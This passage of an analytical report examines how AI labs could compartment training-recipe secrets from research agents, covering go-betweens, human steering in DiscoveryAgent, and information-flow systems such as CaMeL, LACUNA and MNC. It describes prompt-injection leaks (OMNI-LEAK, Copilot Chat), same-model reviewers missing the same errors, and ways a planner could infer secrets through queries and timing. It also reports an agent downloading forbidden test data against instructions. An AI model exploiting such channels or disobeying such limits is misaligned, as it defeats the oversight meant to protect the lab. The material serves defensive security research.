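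A laboratory could use the same check on an orchestrator. It could pause the agent and have a new instance, preferably of a different model, search its files and permissions for unapproved transfers. An auditor could also examine the logs without replacing the agent.

Level 4 also bars developers who work with sensitive insights from using coding assistants that send data to an outside company. One worry is that an assistant with access to all of a company's code could show users the contents of files they aren't allowed to open. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers use prompt injection to steal code and passwords from private projects.

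The ban covers only outside services. A laboratory that runs its own model on its own servers could keep using it, even though the model might see far more of the laboratory's code than any of its users do. The ban would therefore do little to limit an orchestrator at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Where research agents come in

The study barely mentions them. In one sentence among the findings, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that "research automation systems," like coding assistants, might show compartmented information to people without permission to see it. Their coding scheme for the workshop and interview notes had categories for attacks that use agents and for AI systems that leak data because of misaligned behavior, but neither became one of the 44 entries. The closest entries cover coding assistants, planted instructions that make a model run code, and poisoned training data.

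Many of the defenses don't fit agents either. An agent can't sign a nondisclosure agreement, go through a background check or give up foreign travel. The technical measures carry over better, since software can apply access lists and logs to any account. Level 3 already includes monitoring for unusual behavior in service accounts, which programs use, as well as in human users' accounts. But suspicious requests would be harder to identify from an orchestrator, whose requests vary with the research, than from an ordinary program that does the same few things each day.

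Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) are more direct in a later RAND paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*. They write that AI systems doing research inside laboratories have "insider-level access" to the most sensitive code, data and models. Steratore also co-wrote the study of insights. If an agent counts as an insider, levels 1 and 2 are not enough, because insiders are among the attackers that level 3 is meant to stop.

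### The levels applied to agents

The next table, which is not from RAND, applies the levels to an orchestrator and four workers developing the twelve-part recipe, with one worker for each group of settings.

| Level | Possible arrangement | Each worker can reach | The orchestrator can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or 1 | one shared folder, with logins and logs at level 1 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
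| 2 | instructions tell each worker to stay in its own folder | 12 of 12 if it disobeys | 12 of 12 |
| 3 | software locks each folder, and a go-between in each compartment writes summaries | 3 of 12 | summaries only |
| 4 | the same, with separate keys and two approvals per summary | 3 of 12 | summaries only |
| 5 | separate computers with no connection, and people carry the summaries | 3 of 12 | no orchestrator spans the compartments |

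Level 2 is much weaker for agents than for people. A team lead who knows the custom will usually follow it, but planted text may cause an agent to ignore its instructions. A laboratory that relies on agents would do better to go straight to locked folders.

METR already restricts some of its agents' records this way. When a developer gives it access to an unreleased model, only the researchers evaluating that model can generate or read its output. They refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda" and keep a private copy of the code for that evaluation. METR is protecting other companies' secrets, not a recipe of its own, but its practice suggests that a company can restrict access to agents' transcripts as well as to files.

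One measure at level 4, planting slightly altered versions of a recipe to identify which copy leaked, could do harm. A person who finds a strange learning rate may ask about it, but an agent may train a model with it and report a misleading result. The company would have to keep the altered versions away from its agents, but then they would be less likely to help catch a thief who worked through an agent.

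### What could replace the cleared colleague

In RAND's scenario, the cleared colleague has to understand the question, know the recipe and judge what would reveal the recipe. An instance inside the compartment could do the same job and answer in about a minute. It would add little exposure, because the worker there already knows the same 3 parts.

The go-between's weakness is that someone could persuade it to reveal too much. It has to read questions from outside the compartment, and these could contain planted instructions. A go-between that reads the worker's files could also pass an instruction outward in harmless-looking words, as the database agent did in OMNI-LEAK.

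Level 4's second approval would help less if the reviewers were agents than if they were people. Suppose each reviewer misses one revealing summary in ten. Two people who judged independently would both miss one in a hundred. Two instances of the same model would tend to miss the same ones, so the pair might still miss nearly one in ten. The laboratory could use two different models, or have a person do the second check.

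A fixed program that releases only a score would be much harder to trick. It would also be much less useful, because Dr. Chen wants to know how efficiency changes with the data, which a single score doesn't show. The laboratory could let the program release a small table for an approved list of data mixes, but it would have to update the list whenever somebody wanted to try a new mix.

A refusal can reveal something. METR warns its staff that confirming they do *not* have access to a model gives away information by exclusion. If a go-between freely answered questions about three kinds of data and declined to discuss a fourth, the orchestrator would have a good idea that the secret involved the fourth, so a careful go-between would have to refuse some harmless questions too.

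### What the delay costs

Human go-betweens are harder to trick in bulk, but they are slow. Suppose an agent runs ten-minute experiments one after another and has to wait for a summary from another compartment before it can continue. The table shows how many experiments it could finish in a day, using made-up times for the go-between.

| Who passes on the results | Every experiment needs a summary | One experiment in ten needs a summary |
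|---|---|---|
| Agents, directly | 144 | 144 |
| An instance that takes a minute | 131 | 143 |
| People who take half an hour, around the clock | 36 | 111 |
| People who take half an hour, eight hours a day | 12 | 40 |
| People who hand over one drive a day | 1 | 10 |

The loss depends mostly on how often work in one compartment depends on another. A laboratory using human go-betweens around the clock could lose about a quarter of its experiments if it divided its work well, but would lose three quarters if every step depended on another team. The delay would matter less if the agents asked several questions at once or had other work to do while they waited, and it would hardly matter for a training run that takes a week.

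Human go-betweens would also require a lot of staff. If agents made 1,000 requests a day and each took half an hour to answer, the work would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour days. For a company with as many agents as Anthropic, 1,000 requests could be a low estimate. Each of the 63 would need clearance for a compartment and would learn what was in it. The laboratory would be adding dozens of people who could be bribed, tricked or overheard, the risks that worried RAND's experts most.

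A laboratory could have people handle only the rare requests that involve its most valuable settings, and use fixed programs for routine scores. But it would have to decide in advance which settings are most valuable, and it might not know that until it has done the research.

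## DiscoveryAgent: a scientist who chooses each next step

Somebody has to decide what the project does with the answers that go-betweens carry between compartments, and a laboratory could reserve that decision for a person. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a scientist chooses the question for each round of research and agents do most of the work. They wanted to give scientists more control over automated research, not to protect secrets, so applying the system to a laboratory's secrets is again an analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because in one project the agents developed a training recipe for a model that estimates how far away galaxies are.

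### One round, step by step

1. A hypothesis agent reads the research task, the latest round's report and a *memory report*, which brings together what the project has found so far. It proposes several hypotheses, each with a justification and a plan for testing it.
2. The scientist questions an *audit agent*, which can search every earlier query, result and line of code. The scientist then accepts a hypothesis, edits one, asks for more or writes a new one.
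3. A director agent tests the hypothesis. It sends queries, usually up to 10 or 25 a round, to agents that run code or search the web, and it reads a report on each. A reviewer agent criticizes the work along the way.
4. An agent called the *integrator* merges the round's report into the memory report, with instructions to keep every data point and technical detail. Two more agents remove repetition.

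The system can also run without a scientist. In this autonomous mode, the hypothesis agent proposes one hypothesis and the director tests it.

### What steering added

Queen and colleagues compared the two modes on one task, predicting how mutations change the way a protein works. They used 217 sets of laboratory measurements and scored each model on how well its ranking of unseen mutations matched the measured ranking, with 1 for a perfect match. The median score was 0.551 for the steered run and 0.531 for the autonomous run. The steered model did better on 134 of the 217 sets, and the two models ranked second and third among 113 methods.

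The scientist, who had experience with protein models, pushed the agents to learn the effects of mutations directly from the measurements. In the autonomous run, the agents combined the scores of existing models instead.

This is weak evidence for steering because it comes from one run of each mode and one scientist. The agent that wrote the code also used Claude Opus 4.6 for most of the steered run, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, for all of the autonomous run. On the same task, a simpler coding agent scored 0.530 with Opus and 0.505 with Sonnet. That gap is as large as the one between the two modes, although it could be due to chance. Queen and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the lead to steering alone.

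The system also did well on its own at sorting variable stars into seven types, with a balanced accuracy of 86.2%, against 83.6% for a model that used features designed by experts. Human steering seemed to matter more in open-ended studies. An economist had to keep correcting the agents when they drifted into causal claims, and a biologist's audit found that they had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters. Training research is more like the star and protein tasks, since a score usually shows whether a change helped. A laboratory might therefore lose little performance by removing the person who steers, which makes it harder to justify keeping one.

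### Who ends up with the combined record

| Who | Reads | Decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | the proposals, and anything else on request | the next hypothesis |
| Hypothesis agent | the memory report and the latest round's report | which hypotheses to propose |
| Audit agent | any part of the complete record | nothing |
| Director | the hypothesis, the memory report and this round's results | which tests to run |
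| Agent that writes code | its query and the project's code | how to run a test |
| Integrator and its two helpers | the memory report and the new round's report | what the memory report keeps |

The scientist makes the most important decision but may know less than several of the agents. If the system developed the 12-part recipe in the four phases of the Cursor example, one phase per round, the integrator and its two helpers would each end up with all 12 parts. The director would start the last round with nine parts in its context and find the other three. The audit agent could access all 12, and so could the agent that writes code, which starts each query with a fresh context but works in a codebase that documents what earlier agents built.

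In the galaxy project, an astronomer chose the hypotheses for 15 rounds while the agents trained 190 versions of the model, varying the data mix, the architecture and the training settings. In the final round, the astronomer had the agents combine the best training recipes into one group of models.

Instructions did not reliably limit what the agents read, either. Queen and colleagues told the agents to avoid the test data for the protein task, but one in the autonomous run downloaded some. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The researchers then restored an earlier checkpoint, blocked the sources in software and reran the later rounds.

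### Why the audit agent is hard to remove

A laboratory could take away the audit agent, but the scientist may not understand the work without it. Queen and colleagues gave eight reviewers an hour to find 36 errors planted in a paper. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code, could not use AI tools, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the agents' records and an audit agent, and found an average of 3.5 each, still only about a tenth of the total. The groups were tiny, and the test can't separate the value of the records from the value of AI help.

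Access to the record also mattered when agents did the checking alone. Queen and colleagues gave an auditor 50 claims, half of which they had altered. They scored it on how many altered claims it found and how often the claims it flagged had been altered, with 1 as a perfect score. The best auditor scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. A laboratory that gave its auditor only sanitized summaries would be closer to the report-only case.

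The audit agent that scientists used could not edit files or fetch web pages, which blocks some of the ways a recipe could leak. But it could run shell commands, which can normally reach the network, so the laboratory would also have to cut the network connection, as the researchers did in their automated tests.

### What would keep the recipe with people

Agents would have to report only to people. The laboratory could run a separate copy of the system, with its own memory report, for each of the four groups of settings, and let only a person see results from more than one group.

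It would also have to keep any agent from opening the full record. Four audit agents could each cover one group and have access to only 3 of the 12 parts. The scientist would have to combine their answers without using an AI assistant that sees all four conversations, and keep any notes out of folders that agents can search.

Like RAND's go-betweens, the scientist would still pass information between groups with each question. If the scientist asked the architecture agents to test a new layer at the chosen learning rate, the rate would stay in their memory report, and later questions would add more settings. The scientist could hide the choice by asking for tests at all four candidate rates, but that would take four times as many experiments.

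People would also have to merge results as fast as the agents produced them. DiscoveryAgent makes this easier by asking for a decision only between rounds. The economics project used 160 queries over seven rounds, so the economist made six choices, or one for about every 27 queries. If the economist had read every report and written every query, at a made-up 15 minutes per query, the work would have taken 40 hours. Running separate copies of the system would avoid most of that work, because agents could still merge results within each copy, but a person would have to merge results between copies.

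### Can people keep up?

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern." It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that the claim rests on OpenAI's own metrics.

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and help with the longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But by mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who did nothing but merge results would have about 2.6 hours to spend on each of those agent days.

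These figures don't show how well people understood the work or how much of it they merged. An intervention could be a small correction or a new plan. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) add in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can intervene after looking only at the output, without understanding the code. An AI classifier judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. The 3.1 figure measures running time, not the number of results that somebody has to read.

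*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence on reading, although it comes from a software company, not a research laboratory. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026.

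| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests with comments rose by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21/39), close to the growth in reviewers. Careful reading seems to have increased with the number of reviewers rather than the number of pull requests.

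A person who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely, and the study did not measure understanding. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed stable, which shows no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but that measure misses many defects. The company also had unusually large AI budgets. Merging research results is probably harder than reviewing code because the reader has to consider several results at once.

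Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor nearly tripled the amount of code they submitted. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. These projects are closer to AI research, but work inside a leading laboratory may differ.

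According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review is already the bottleneck inside Anthropic. Anthropic is more cautious in the passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote from its own report, where it predicts a bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

### Accountability and the temptation to delegate

Putting people in charge of merging helps with secrecy and also means someone can explain the result and answer for it. Bodkin and colleagues want to test this with *comprehension audits*. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for about 90 minutes, during which they could not use AI to produce their answers. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they understood it. If the people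 responsible could not explain a quarter of all contributions, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case (1 − 0.75¹⁷).

A company could use these audits to blame staff for systems they can't control, so Bodkin and colleagues make understanding a shared responsibility and forbid retaliation. The shared standard also suits a divided recipe, because different people can answer for different parts. But it could miss a problem in how two parts interact if nobody understands both. Nobody has tried the audits in a leading laboratory yet.

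The audits would also increase the number of people who know the recipe. Outside auditors would need the code, the documentation and the company's proprietary methods, and Bodkin and colleagues want the auditors to rotate. Even without auditors, one integrator may not be enough. The astronomer in the galaxy project worked with a doctoral student and a more experienced postdoctoral researcher.

The main secrecy benefit is that no AI agent's context or log would contain the whole recipe. But spies would concentrate on the few people who had it, as with the small circle around Groves. The AI agents would also be idle while those people read and slept, as with RAND's go-betweens.

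Staff already feel pressure to hand the reading to agents. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world," and "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first produced. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which Claude starts most of the agents and people step in only for exceptions. He said Anthropic was "pushing toward" it.

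A tired scientist could undo the arrangement by pasting the four groups' reports into an assistant and asking for a summary, which would put all 12 parts into one instance's context. Information-flow control could block this, but the scientist would then have to read the reports without an assistant's help, and Selsam says researchers are giving up that kind of reading.

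## Planners that handle results they cannot read: LACUNA and MNC

An orchestrator could direct the merging of results without reading them, which none of the arrangements so far allow. It would refer to each result by a name, such as "result 7", and write a program that tells other components what to do with it. Researchers developed this technique mainly to keep planted instructions, like those in OMNI-LEAK, away from the agent that makes the plan. They have tested it on office work, customer service and software projects, not on research into training methods.

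### Planning by name

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection*, proposed an assistant with two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never reads text from outside, which goes to a quarantined model with no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries material between them. If a user wants a summary of an email, the controller fetches the email, stores it as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model outputs an instruction to summarize VAR1. The controller then passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and shows it to the user. Willison called his proposal "pretty bad" because it would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

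Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) fixed a flaw in this design, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose the assistant has to send Bob a document, and his address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, so text planted in the notes could make it return the attacker's address. In CaMeL, the planning model writes the whole plan as a short program. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can refuse to send a document to an address from an untrusted source. Someone still has to write and maintain the rules for what it should refuse.

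Many agents have no such separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular assistants that run on users' own machines and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

### How LACUNA passes on a classified value

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name from EPFL, a Swiss university. Its agents act by writing code, and a compiler checks the code before any of it runs. LACUNA's container for secret data comes from TACIT, an earlier system described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

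Suppose a company wants another firm's model to plan the analysis of a confidential contract without showing it the contract.

1. The software reads the contract and puts it in a container marked as classified. If the planning model tries to print the container, it sees only the word "Classified" and a row of asterisks.
2. The planning model receives the task, the surrounding code, and the names and types of the available variables. It learns that the container holds text, but not what the text is.
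3. The planning model writes a program. To work on the contract, the program must give the container a function. The container applies the function to its contents and puts the result in a new classified container.
4. The compiler accepts the function only if it cannot affect anything outside itself. Opening a file, using the network or printing to the screen each requires a special value, called a *capability*, and the compiler tracks which capabilities every function uses. A function that tried to email the contract would need one, so the compiler would reject the program.
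5. If the compiler finds an error, no part of the program runs. The planning model receives the error messages and tries again.
6. Inside the function, the program can call a second model that runs on the company's own computers. This model reads the contract and writes code to suit it, and the compiler checks that code under the same rule.

TACIT already allowed a trusted model to summarize classified text. LACUNA adds the sixth step, in which the trusted model can write new code after seeing the container's contents. Without that step, the planning model has to write all the code before anyone has looked inside.

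TACIT's container also has an operation that joins two classified values into a classified pair, so a planner can merge results without reading either one. Taking a value out of its container requires a permission the planner doesn't have.

### What the compiler can guarantee

Odersky and colleagues assume that the planning model may be actively helping an attacker, so the protection does not rely on it behaving well. It depends on the compiler, the software library and the trusted model, which must not retain what it reads. Developers also have to switch on a "safe mode", which bans language features that could get around the checks.

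Secrets can still leak. A program could deliberately run longer when the secret has a certain value, so anyone timing the program would learn something about it. The compiler also can't check what a separate program does after the agent starts it. Zhao and colleagues add that the protection is only as tight as the permissions the developer grants, and that code can pass every check and still do the wrong thing.

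### What the tests measured

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project that contained passwords and confidential documents. Some trials included planted instructions, and in others the user asked for the secrets. With the container, no secret appeared in the agent's output in any of the 131 trials per model. Without it, secrets appeared in 2 trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 for MiniMax M2.5.

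The container didn't seem to make the agents less useful. With it, they completed 99.2% and 90.0% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3% and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's low figure without the container is partly due to their time limits. Some of the tasks required handling text that the planner couldn't see, such as summarizing a confidential incident report.

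Zhao and colleagues tested LACUNA on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material an agent reads during banking, travel and office tasks. The attacks succeeded in 8 of 1,898 trials. The trials measured whether an attacker could misdirect the agent, but did not separately test whether a trusted model working inside a container could leak what it read.

On 392 simulated customer-service tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That gap of 14 percentage points is large, though the paper describes the two as "on par". On the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's code, and the model had to rewrite code about seven times per task. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, completed 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls.

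In TACIT's tests on two of the same kinds of task, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher when they wrote checked code than when they used ordinary tool calls. LACUNA's losses may therefore come from its more ambitious style of programming, in which the model's code also controls how the agent runs, rather than from the compiler's checks. In both sets of customer-service tests, the planner could read the data, so the results don't show how hiding it would affect performance.

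A Microsoft study, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), came closer to measuring that loss. Its planner stores sensitive tool results under names and reveals limited facts about them when necessary. On AgentDojo, it performed 6.3% worse than a basic planner that read everything. The drop is modest, but office tasks rarely require the planner to think hard about how two results affect each other.

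### MNC: the least a coordinator needs

Some decisions do require the planner to read something. *MNC* (Minimum-Necessary Communication; Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) limits what an agent with private facts tells a coordinator. In the paper's example, one agent knows when a user is free and why, but the coordinator only needs a time for a meeting. Deleting words such as "medical" may not protect the user, because a pattern of absences can reveal the reason for them.

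Xu and colleagues call a disclosure *sufficient* if the recipient can complete its declared operation using only that disclosure and public information. A disclosure is *minimum-necessary* if it is sufficient and every less risky option on a list prepared for the application is insufficient. Because the second definition depends on the list, Xu and colleagues don't claim that their method finds the smallest possible disclosure.

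1. The application sets a contract for each disclosure. The contract names the purpose, the recipient and the permitted facts, and states how long the disclosure lasts, where it may go next, and whether anyone may save it in memory.
2. The application produces several candidate messages, for example a full explanation, an edited summary, one derived fact, or a receipt confirming that the work is done.
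3. A validator removes any candidate that breaks the contract or leaves the coordinator unable to do its job.
4. The system sends the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk. One version also adds up the risk of everything it has already disclosed and stops when the total reaches a budget.
5. A monitor enforces the contract whenever an agent later tries to forward, log, save or retrieve the message.

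If no candidate passes, the system can give the private computation to a trusted *broker*, ask the user or give up.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents with private information have to coordinate. They ran every scenario with three small models, or 600 runs per method. To measure leakage, they compared an attacker who saw the agents' internal messages with one who saw only the public result. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points more often the attacker who saw the messages guessed the private fact, for the most successful of five attackers.

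| What the agents share | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 37.3% | 32.6 points |
| Rewritten messages, with no control over later use | 32.5% | 6.3 points |
| Receipts only | 52.8% | 3.5 points |
| MNC | 56.7% | 3.5 points |
| MNC with a risk budget | 47.3% | 2.6 points |
| MNC with a risk budget and a broker | 37.8% | 1.7 points |

The agents did better when they shared less, which fits *AOrchestra*'s finding that workers did best with only the relevant history. But the application's designers had already decided which facts would be enough, so they had probably done part of the coordinator's work. In open-ended research, designers would face the problem the Los Alamos scientists raised, since nobody can say in advance who will need to know what.

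Sending only receipts protected the private facts as well as MNC did, so most of the gain seems to come from keeping messages short and fixed in form. The contracts mattered more after a message arrived. When the methods sent identical text, agents could break the rules by forwarding, logging or saving it 99.9% of the time if the system only rewrote messages, but 0.4% of the time under MNC. In a laboratory, such a rule could keep a worker's result out of something like Cursor's Field Guide, but it would not remove the result from the context of a coordinator that had already read it.

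The figures are a weak guide to how a current model would perform, because the models tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main paper gives two success rates for the version with a budget, 47.3% in the comparison above and 54.8% at the budget it recommends, without explaining the difference.

### When the private facts matter to the decision

Training research often resembles another of the study's tests, in which the coordinator needed evidence derived from the private facts. Across 400 such cases, agents that shared everything completed 86.5% of the tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. MNC cut exposure to 4.2% but completed only 68.4%. Adding the budget and the broker raised completion to 80.4% and reduced exposure to 1.6%.

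The broker handled 41.6% of the cases in that last version, and it had to read the private facts to do so. A laboratory whose settings depend heavily on one another would send many of its hardest questions to the broker, which would become the new integrator. The broker's answers might still not help the coordinator much. In the MAGPIE runs, Xu and colleagues counted 293 cases with a broker available in which the coordinator failed to work the answers it received into its next plan, compared with 102 under plain MNC.

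How much the coordinator knows depends mainly on what job the laboratory gives it. In the twelve-part example, if its declared operation is to choose which of two layer designs goes into the next run, it needs only two names and two scores. If its operation is to suggest a better design, it needs the designs themselves and probably the learning rate, and MNC would correctly disclose all of this.

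### Which research steps work by reference

Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer would solve it, whatever the data are. A planner that just passes names around can complete only these tasks. For other tasks, it must read a value itself or have another model read it.

Suppose the four workers put their settings and alternatives into classified containers, and the planner sees only the names. The next table applies the distinction to steps in developing the recipe.

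| Research step | What the planner can do | What reads the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule runs | list which named settings go into each run | the training program |
| Choose among tested options | write the rule "keep the option with the highest score" | nothing new, since the rule needs only scores |
| Adjust a number | write a rule such as "halve the batch size if the run crashes" | the function inside the container |
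| Assemble the final configuration | join the 12 names in one list | the training program |
| Explain why two settings interact | nothing | a model inside the container, or a person |
| Propose an experiment based on that explanation | nothing | a model inside the container, or a person |

The planner's held share stays at 0 of 12 unless it suggested the settings itself. If it wrote the list of four learning rates to test, it already knows the candidates.

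In the earlier learning-rate example, the new layer did best at rate 2, while the laboratory had chosen rate 3. A planner could test both layers at all four rates, referring to the rates only by name, and keep the best combination, which scores 66, without knowing the rates' values. It could also have a fixed search rule try more values near the best rate. Much routine tuning works this way.

The planner could not find out why the new layer did worse at some rates. Suppose the layer's outputs grew as they passed through the network and made training unstable. A researcher who saw the design might add a step that rescales the outputs, and the layer might then work well at every rate. The planner would keep testing rates, because it could not tell from the scores that the layer needed changing.

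A model inside the container could find this improvement. The planner would give it the named layer design, the learning rate and the scores, and it would return a new design in another classified container, which the planner could test without reading. The model inside would know every part it was given but would have no network connection or tools for sending them out. It could even use the same weights as the planner, because the protection comes from separating the secrets from the means of sending them.

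This would cover most of what an orchestrator does, but the planner still wouldn't learn the reason for the change, so it couldn't use that reason to decide, for example, that the work on batch sizes was no longer worth continuing. The next model inside a container would need the classified notes from previous rounds to build on earlier explanations, and these notes would gradually come to describe the whole recipe. People would have to open them to check the reasoning, and a laboratory would have to guard the notes and the inner model's logs as carefully as an orchestrator's transcript.

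### The component that opens everything

The training program has to read all 12 settings to train the final model. It runs on a large computer, writes files and uses a network, so it can't be one of the isolated functions that the compiler accepts. The laboratory would have to make it a trusted program with permission to open the containers, much like the build system in RAND's third security level. The full recipe is safer there than in an orchestrator's context, because an ordinary program doesn't follow instructions planted in the text it reads.

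The compiler's guarantee stops there. Training programs usually write their settings to a configuration file, and often to logs and saved copies of the model. An agent investigating a crashed run would normally read these files first. The laboratory could have a model inside a container read them and give the planner one answer from a fixed list, such as "out of memory" or "bad data". Willison allows the same exception in his design, because software can check that the answer is on the list.

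### What the planner can still work out

Short answers can together reveal a recipe, even if each one is on the approved list. A planner that knew four candidates for each setting could identify the whole recipe with 24 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, two per setting. Scores can also reveal settings, as in the learning-rate example. A limit on total disclosure, like MNC's risk budget, addresses this directly, but a project that runs for months would either use up the budget or need a very large one.

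A planner also learns from how long the runs take. A network with twice as many layers takes roughly twice as long to train on the same data and needs more memory. The laboratory could round these figures, but a planner that schedules expensive computers needs to know roughly how long each run will take.

Letting the planner look at a value occasionally would make its work easier. *SPIDES* (2026), a design for web-browsing agents, has a tool for this. When the planner opens a hidden value, the system applies that value's restrictions to the planner's whole context. SPIDES enforces the limits on who may receive the information only after untrusted text could have influenced the planner, but a laboratory protecting a recipe would probably want them always enforced.

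Under that stricter rule, a planner that looked at the learning rate could send messages only to recipients cleared for training settings. If it then looked at the layer design, recipients would also need clearance for architecture. None of the four workers is cleared for both, so the planner could no longer brief any of them. The laboratory could shut it down and start a new planner from the program the old one wrote before looking at either setting. That program would be safer to hand over than the notes Cursor's planners leave behind, because it contains the names of the settings but not their values.
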